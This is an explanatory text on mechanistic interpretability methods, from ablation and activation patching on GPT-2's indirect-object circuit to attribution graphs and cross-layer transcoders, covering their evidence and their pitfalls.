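An ablation needs only one prompt. The researcher runs the model normally, then runs it again with one component's output replaced by something uninformative, such as zeros. Later components recompute as usual. If the right answer's score falls, the component was contributing to that score on that prompt.

The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. A difference of 3.5 makes the right answer about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, since e^3.5 ≈ 33.

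Setting a component's output to zero is an arbitrary choice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results this way in *Interpretability in the Wild*, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This keeps what those prompts have in common and removes what varies between them.

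Activation patching uses two prompts. In an example from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the model first runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves one component's activation. The model then runs on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of its own. If it now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to recall where the landmark is. The result is often a fraction:

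recovery = (patched score − unpatched score) / (score on the other prompt − unpatched score)

Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt and 2 after the patch. The patch then recovers (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75% of the difference between the two prompts. Barez and colleagues warn that this fraction can fall below 0 or rise far above 1, especially when the two prompts have nearly equal scores.

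*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that patching works in two directions. Noising puts a component's activation from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the relevant information, into a normal run to test whether the component is necessary. Denoising puts the component's normal activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

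Both kinds of patch change the input of everything downstream, so a large effect doesn't show which route carried it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to narrow down the route. To test whether an attention head affects the output directly, they take that head's output from the second prompt and hold all other heads at their original values. The change can then reach the output only through the residual stream and the MLPs. To test the head's influence on a specific later head, they send the change only to that head and let the rest of the network recompute.

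*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three effects that such experiments measure. A component's total effect is the change in the output when the consequences of intervening on it can spread through the whole network. Its direct effect includes only the change that travels straight to the output, and its indirect effect only the change that travels through other components.

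For example, suppose component a adds 2 to the answer's score, component b reads a and adds a/2, and the score is a + b = 3. Setting a to zero also sets b to zero, so the score drops by 3, which is a's total effect. Setting a to zero while holding b at 1 lowers the score by 2, which is the direct effect. Keeping a's own contribution but letting b respond as if a were zero lowers the score by 1, which is the indirect effect. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here, but they need not in a non-linear network. The indirect effect that Mueller and colleagues measure runs from the input through the component, so it corresponds to the component's total effect as defined here.

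### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang and colleagues used these methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They studied a task they called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 examples built from 15 sentence templates, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For patching, they made the second prompt by putting three unrelated names into the same template, which kept the grammar but left no right answer.

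Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find three attention heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) with a large positive direct effect on it. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the right name. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, the heads' output ranked that name among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

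Path patching into the name movers' inputs then identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that direct them to Mary by steering them away from the repeated name. These four heads depend on others that operate at the second "John" and pass on the position of the first. Patching the four heads lowered the logit difference, and altering only the position signal produced at least 88% of that drop. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position produced less than 8% of it.

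The proposed algorithm therefore finds the names, rules out the repeated one and copies the other. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including some that make the right answer less likely. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the logit difference was still 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

They call this agreement faithfulness, a narrower use of the word than usual because it compares only the final outputs. A simpler circuit that left out the opposing heads and some others came even closer to the full model, within 0.1, but was easier to prove incomplete.

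### When removing a part changes nothing

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had begun copying the name, and the researchers added eight of these backups to the circuit.

A tiny example shows why ablating one component at a time can miss what matters. Suppose two components produce a = 1 and b = 1, and the output is max(a, b). Removing a leaves an output of 1, and so does removing b, which wrongly suggests that neither matters. Removing both gives 0. If the output were min(a, b) instead, removing either component would give 0. The direction of the patch matters too:

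| Output rule | Both at 1 | One changed to 0 | Both at 0 | One changed from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With max, noising a single component doesn't change the output, while denoising either one restores it fully. With min, the results are reversed. An experimenter who only noises or only denoises components could miss both of them under one of the rules.

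GPT-2's MLPs behave somewhat like the max case. When Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP other than the first, the model still performed well, but when they removed all the MLPs after the first, it could not do the task at all. Their circuit analysis left the MLPs intact, so it doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute.

Wang and colleagues checked for missing parts by requiring the circuit and the full model to behave alike even when both lose the same components. In the max example, a circuit containing only component *a* reproduces the model's output of 1. When *a* is removed from both, the circuit outputs 0 but the model still outputs 1, which shows that the circuit is missing a component.

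A full check would have to test every subset of the circuit. Even with each head counted only once, 26 heads have 2^26, or about 67 million, subsets, and each requires runs over many sentences. Tests on random subsets and whole groups of heads found no serious mismatch. A greedy search, which added one component at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, found sets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference.

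Finding a circuit requires a larger search. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, which is manageable, but about 2 × 10^43 subsets, so automated methods take shortcuts. ACDC, from 2023, goes through the connections one at a time and deletes those whose removal hardly changes the output. This takes far fewer tests but doesn't guarantee finding everything. Applied to max(a, b), such a procedure deletes a, then has to keep b, and returns b alone. If it starts with b, it returns a. Barez and colleagues list sensitivity to pruning order among ACDC's weaknesses, and this example shows how two runs can return different circuits that both reproduce the output.

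### Networks that repair themselves

The backup name movers change what they do after the ablation, whereas both components in the max example were active all along. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with backup components. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

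Researchers gave a language model factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured two effects of each layer on the score of the model's preferred answer. The first was the layer's direct effect. The second was the total effect of ablating the layer, which meant replacing its output with its output on other prompts. The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers. In the examples the researchers examined, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, and some MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it by less.

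The earlier two-component network shows this if b is 2 − a/2 instead of a/2. With a = 2, b is still 1 and the output is still 3. Setting a to zero raises b to 2, so the output falls only to 2. The direct effect of a is still 2, but its total effect is 1. Ablating a correctly measures what the network loses without it, but underestimates what a contributed in the normal run.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect, called self-repair, by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the model did better without the head.

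Some of the repair, possibly about 30%, came from the rescaling step before the final scores. This step divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and the remaining contributions count for more. For example, suppose a token has a score of 20, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes the remaining contributions count for 2% more. The score becomes 19.5 × 1.02 = 19.89, a drop of only 0.11, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

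### Testing the algorithm as well as the parts

Causal abstraction tests whether the important heads in a network carry out a particular algorithm, which a list of those heads doesn't establish. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables with a part of the network, and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the underlying idea as a theory of when a coarser causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one.

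The check uses an interchange intervention, which is activation patching where the proposed algorithm predicts the resulting output. In the earlier toy networks, this means replacing the sum with the 10 computed in a run on (4, 6). The algorithm "add, then double" predicts an output of 20. The first network outputs 20 and passes, while the variant in which half of the result bypasses the sum outputs 17 and fails.

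Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, note that an algorithm scoring 100% is a faithful explanation for the interventions performed, but that scores that high are uncommon. A related test, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with ones from inputs that are equivalent according to the explanation. If the explanation is correct, the output should stay the same.

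One possible algorithm for the name task determines whether the repeated name came first or second, then picks the name in the other position. Suppose the main prompt has "John and Mary" and repeats John, so the answer is Mary. The other prompt puts the repeated name second. If the researcher replaces the main prompt's position variable with the one from that prompt, the algorithm should pick the *first* name in the main prompt and answer "John". Wu and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 where patching made the model's answers match this prediction about 70% of the time. A direction is a weighted combination of activations, and patching along it changes that combination without changing the rest.

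The same method complicates the original account of the circuit. No single head in layer 8 carried the position variable on its own; each had an accuracy of 0%. The two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in that layer reached less than 20% together. In a later layer, the strongest name mover also scored 0% for carrying the name on its own, and Wu and colleagues needed up to 11 heads from that layer to get near the maximum. The individual heads do matter, but the tasks are shared among more heads than their labels suggest.

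High accuracy can also support an uninformative explanation. Wu and colleagues point out that "return the other prompt's answer" is itself an algorithm. A patch that always turns "Paris" into "Rome" fits that algorithm perfectly but reveals very little about how the model finds a city.

### A patch that creates its own route

Researchers often don't know which direction represents a variable, so they use training to find one. Distributed alignment search, the method behind the 70% result, adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. Makelov and colleagues showed that the method can find a direction that the model does not use.

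Makelov and colleagues' toy network takes a number x, computes three internal values, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and outputs 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3, which equals x. The signal travels through h3. h1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output. h2 is connected to the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

The network's internal values (h1, h2, h3) are (1, 0, 1) when x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) when x = 5. Patching h3 from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch adds half of the difference in h1 to h2, where it can affect the output. However, no input to this network makes h2 equal 2.

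Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how far each patch moved the model towards the wrong name. At 100% the model on average prefers neither name, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one.

| What the patch replaced | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
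|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, keeping only the part that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, keeping only the part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

If the MLP normally carried the position signal, patching all of it should work at least roughly as well as patching one direction in it, but the effect vanished when the whole MLP was patched. Even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, it was possible to find a direction with a stronger effect. The residual stream passed the same tests.

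Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that the patch reveals a real fact about how the network represents information, and that good directions also fail the test for illusions. When they apply the test to h3 in the toy network, keeping only the part of h3's direction that can affect the output, they get 1.8 instead of 5, so even the obviously correct direction looks illusory.

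That calculation depends on the scale used. Wu and colleagues leave the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length, while Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length 1. Rescaling that part to length 1 gives an output of exactly 5 for both h3 and the suspicious direction. With either scale, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, because only one direction can affect a single output number. The objection therefore weakens the toy example more than the GPT-2 results.

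Makelov and colleagues concede that redefining the toy network's internal values could make the suspicious direction the "real" one. In GPT-2, however, this would mean mixing MLP activations with residual-stream activations that bypass the MLP, which seems a strained way to describe the network.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the numbers. They think an accuracy of 4.2% looks like a failure to find anything. The shift towards the wrong name can also be large when the probabilities barely change. If an intervention lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the shift is about 50%, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components share the signal, so one that consistently supplies half the shift is important, and three like it would change the answer.

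The two groups mostly agree about what the patch does but disagree about whether it is evidence of how the model works without the patch. The MLP direction is poor evidence of that, because replacing the entire MLP activation with one the model actually produces has almost none of the patch's effect.

The problem extends to stored facts. Makelov and colleagues also found directions in a larger GPT-2 model that changed its answer about a landmark's location, although patching the whole layer did almost nothing. They proved that a small weight edit can have the same effect as such a patch. Changing a fact by editing a layer is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the fact there.

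### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the 87% figure for the name circuit by varying how the test worked. An experimenter has to choose the size of the components, the replacement value and the token positions. The experimenter also has to decide whether to ablate whole components or single connections, whether to remove or restore the signal, and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. Seven earlier papers that Miller and colleagues compared had all made different combinations of these choices.

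The score varied greatly with the ablation method. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using values from individual prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position.

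The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. The circuit matches the model well on average, but it matches badly on many individual prompts, where Miller and colleagues found scores spread widely around the average, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

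There may be no single right setting, because the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. The model reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection appears essential under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but unnecessary under patching from another input, which replaces it with identical information. Three automated search methods had seemed to fail on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues judged them against the one appropriate to the ablation used.

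An explanation that names particular connections should be tested on only those connections, but researchers often keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this inflated a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in experiments with a copying task on five models.

### Evidence that holds up

A large effect from a patch shows that changing this activation in this way changes the answer on these prompts, even if the network compensates elsewhere. The absence of an effect is much weaker evidence, because a backup or a parallel route could hide a component's role. It is harder still to show that a circuit accounts for all of a behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

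The position signal in GPT-2 is probably the best-supported part of the name circuit, since several kinds of evidence point to it. Wang and colleagues found it by path patching, without training a direction. Makelov and colleagues then calculated which direction in the residual stream most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. They calculated this from the heads themselves, without searching for a patch that changes the answer. The calculated direction had a similarity of 0.78 to one they had trained separately, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Patching along the calculated direction also reversed the average preference between the names, and the trained direction worked on new names, objects and sentence templates.

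The evidence for the exact list of 26 heads is weaker. Makou and colleagues cite later work in which the circuit failed on some ordinary inputs, and other work in which circuits extracted from single prompts fell into distinct families.

Wang and colleagues also used the proposed algorithm to predict a mistake. If the model rules out whichever name appears twice, repeating the other name should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence about Mary's day between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model then rated the wrong name more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not explain the increase. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that the four heads that influence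 the name movers now attended to the second "Mary" as well, a behavior their analysis had not covered.

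## How do attribution graphs lay out a model's steps?

Ablation and patching can test a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter, and attribution graphs are a way to find one to test. An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate concepts that appear to lead from the words of one prompt to the model's next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed and much later work follows. The graph describes a more readable model trained to imitate parts of the original, so even a graph that describes the imitation exactly can be wrong about the original.

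### From neurons to features

A single neuron in an MLP often responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a much wider network to express the same information in sparse features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.

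A transcoder is a network of this kind that takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

Each row of W_enc holds the pattern that one feature responds to, and JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write there:

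ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

Training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and the MLP's real output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for having many features active at once.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper's transcoder has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active on an average token.

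A replacement model is the original network run with the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP. It is a rough copy: in an 18-layer research model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so it contained few easy cases. Small errors in early layers also grow as they pass through later ones.

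### Frozen attention and error nodes

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that stays closer to the original. They run the original on the prompt and record how much each attention head draws from each position, along with the numbers that the rescaling steps divide by. They hold both fixed in the replacement model. At every layer and token position, they also add an error node, which supplies the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's output. If an MLP's real output in some direction is 5 and the transcoder's features supply 4.2, the error node supplies 0.8.

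The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original model on the prompt it was built for, but only because error nodes supply whatever the features miss. Even if the features contributed nothing, the error nodes would supply the full values and the match would still be perfect. Error nodes have no incoming edges and nobody can interpret them, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one.

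With attention and rescaling frozen, everything that lies between two features is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a later target feature t therefore has an exact weight:

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}, where w_{s→t} = Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_{ℓ→t} e_t

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_{s,ℓ} is what the source writes at layer ℓ per unit of activation, and e_t is the pattern the target responds to. J_{ℓ→t} describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry information from layer ℓ to the target. The sum runs over the layers between the two features.

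The edges coming into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has three incoming edges. A "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, a "say a capital" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.4 contributes 0.8, and an error node contributes −0.3. The total is 2.5, so if the threshold is 1, the feature's activation is 2.5. Each edge shows only a direct effect, so an effect that runs through other features appears as a path of several edges.

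### Pruning, labelling and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges coming into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If M is the matrix of rescaled edges, the matrix of influences is

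M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. Because the calculation ignores signs, two strong paths that cancel each other out both look important.

People label each feature by hand after reading examples of text on which it is active. They also group features into supernodes, the boxes in the published diagrams. In one prompt that called for the acronym of a made-up organisation, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts and spellings. The researchers merged the three because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

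Researchers also use their judgement to choose the prompt, set the pruning thresholds, which Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary, and decide which part of the pruned graph to draw. The drawings often leave out features that are necessary but dull, such as those that identify a prompt as a maths problem. The researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified drawings account for. In a related method, there was a large gap between what the program found and what people read. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit fully reproduced the measured behaviour.

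Feature labels can be wrong too. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several features for adding numbers when they relied on text examples. They discovered this only because arithmetic, unlike most concepts, let them check each feature on every possible input.

Researchers can at least avoid choosing labels to fit the results. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, took further precautions when extending the method to image generators. They built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention worked. In ten experiments, annotators judged the images without knowing which came from an altered model.

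### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group labelled "say a capital", which makes capital cities more likely as the next word. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both activate "say Austin". A more direct path also runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

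They then tested the graph on the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

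In the most informative experiment, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second graph for the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found "California" features where the first graph had "Texas" ones. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence that later parts of the original model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital. If the model relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, we wouldn't expect California features to produce Sacramento. The swap doesn't show how much the Texas route and the shortcut each contribute to the normal answer. The interventions were also stronger than anything that happens in an ordinary run. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero is often not enough to change a prediction, and that features taken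 from another prompt often have to be activated much more strongly than usual. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. Swapping in places that were not US states sometimes required even stronger activation.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one word at a time, to improvise its rhymes, choosing a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

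The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. The graph for the earlier word "like" also contained the "rabbit" features, which promoted features for making comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit". When they suppressed both words and added "green", the final word changed only if they did so at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

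These results concern what the original model wrote, so they are evidence that the planned word really influenced the line. How often the model plans is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning more strictly, in two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to the future word. For example, a representation of "Austin" that is active before the model writes "is" counts as backward planning only if it helps produce "is", which would be easy to predict without it.

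One study tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using transcoders that each cover a single layer. One task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that expects to write "accountant" should write "an" first. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The largest model's graphs contained "accountant" features that promoted "an", mostly by activating other features. Removing such features made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five improved the choice where a model had failed. Neither intervention had much effect on cases that called for "a", which is more common and probably needs no planning. The mid-sized models often had the right features even though they did worse on the task.

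On rhyming couplets, the Qwen-3 models gave a different result from Claude. The largest Qwen-3 model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from each new line and found that the rest of the line made the new rhyme no easier to produce than the original line did. The largest model's graphs suggest that it usually retrieves the rhyme near the end of the second line by attending back to the first. Occasionally it prepares a short phrase such as "in the night".

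Both kinds of planning improved with size, so Claude 3.5 Haiku may plan further ahead because it is more capable. The comparison can't establish this because both the models and the transcoders differed.

### How much a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from these successes, and they believe even those cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

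Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of readable parts instead of error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt without reaching an error node. If a chain has three links and error nodes supply 10% of the influence at each, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

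*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for Qwen3-8B averaged over 100 prompts. Its best transcoder has a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617, compared with 0.897 and 0.589 for the older type of transcoder. A replacement score of 0.617 means that nearly two-fifths of the influence cannot be traced to the prompt, even before pruning. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt to different sizes, counting the removed nodes as errors. Its completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with 55.

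An average also hides the prompts where the method fails altogether. In one case, a user asked for malware in garbled spelling and the model refused. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't tell what triggered the refusal.

Freezing attention leaves another kind of gap in the graph. After a story that mentions "Aunt Sally", a model that reads "Aunt" again will predict "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but left out how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. A graph would also omit much of the GPT-2 circuit for choosing a name, because several of the circuit's heads work by changing where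 other heads attend.

Graphs also normally leave out inactive features, although a model may give an answer because something suppressed its "can't answer" features. Each graph covers only one prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, 2025) points out that a graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin but not how it stores facts about capitals in general.

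### Experiments that have to agree with the graph

Researchers check a graph by changing features in the original model, but some of these checks are almost certain to succeed. Suppose the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B. A's activation is 3 and the weight between them is 0.5, so A contributes 1.5 to B's input. If a researcher reverses A's sign, A contributes −1.5 and B's input falls by 3. If attention stays frozen and nothing else between A and B responds, the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. B is also a feature of the transcoder, so a drop in B doesn't show that the original model uses anything like B.

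The usual procedure creates these conditions. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding the change at each of them could count the same effect several times. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and then let the model run normally. They point out that direct effects on features up to that layer are guaranteed to agree with the graph. Changing A therefore tests the graph's predictions only further along, for the features that B activates and for the output.

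In the Dallas case, part of the fall in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas" may follow from the arithmetic, but the original model's own later layers produced "Sacramento". For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as their most important evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* also treats the swap as a partly independent check, because a transcoder that misrepresented the original model would tend to predict effects that don't appear in that model's behaviour.

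Broader tests give mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew with each layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged badly. In their case studies, the researchers usually changed whole supernodes and reported the layer that gave the largest effect. Such tests can confirm the rough outline of a mechanism but not the individual edges.

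### Memorising an answer that the model computes

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output by a different method from the MLP's own, a failure that Anthropic's researchers call mechanistic unfaithfulness. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates it with a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these pieces. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one input, p, which has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a feature that was active on p and produced the whole answer at once, even though the original network does not treat p specially.

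The sparsity penalty favours the memorised answer because it needs only one active feature on p, while the honest method needs three. Both give the right output, so the reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them.

The original network and a feature that memorises the input p = (1, 1, 1) give different outputs when the input changes a little. Suppose the memorising feature is ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), and it writes its value to all three outputs. On p its value is 3 − 2 = 1, so the outputs are correctly (1, 1, 1). If x1 falls to 0.5, the original network gives (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature on its own gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An explanation based on this feature would wrongly include x1 among the causes of the second and third outputs.

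Olah found that the problem largely disappeared in the toy model when training also penalised differences between the transcoder's and the network's rates of change. He describes the work as preliminary and all its claims as low-confidence. He also doubts that real transcoders should match these rates perfectly, since superposition probably adds small effects that an explanation should ignore.

### Several steps rewritten as one

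Cross-layer transcoders can also hide steps the model takes, because they make graphs easier to read by collapsing chains of similar features. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1 that write to all the later layers. This helps if the model is only repeating the same information. But the single-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph did not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful if this reinforcement also happens in the original model.

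*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows the problem in a network with a known mechanism. The network receives four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d. Its first layer determines whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer determines whether both are true. With enough pressure towards sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using no second-layer features. Only four of the 16 possible input combinations give a "yes", so first-layer features could recognise them and write the final answer directly. The resulting graph has edges from the inputs to the two comparisons and to the answer. It has none from the comparisons to the answer, although the real network computes the answer from them.

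The reason lies in the penalty for active features. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature with activation a adds

λ tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)

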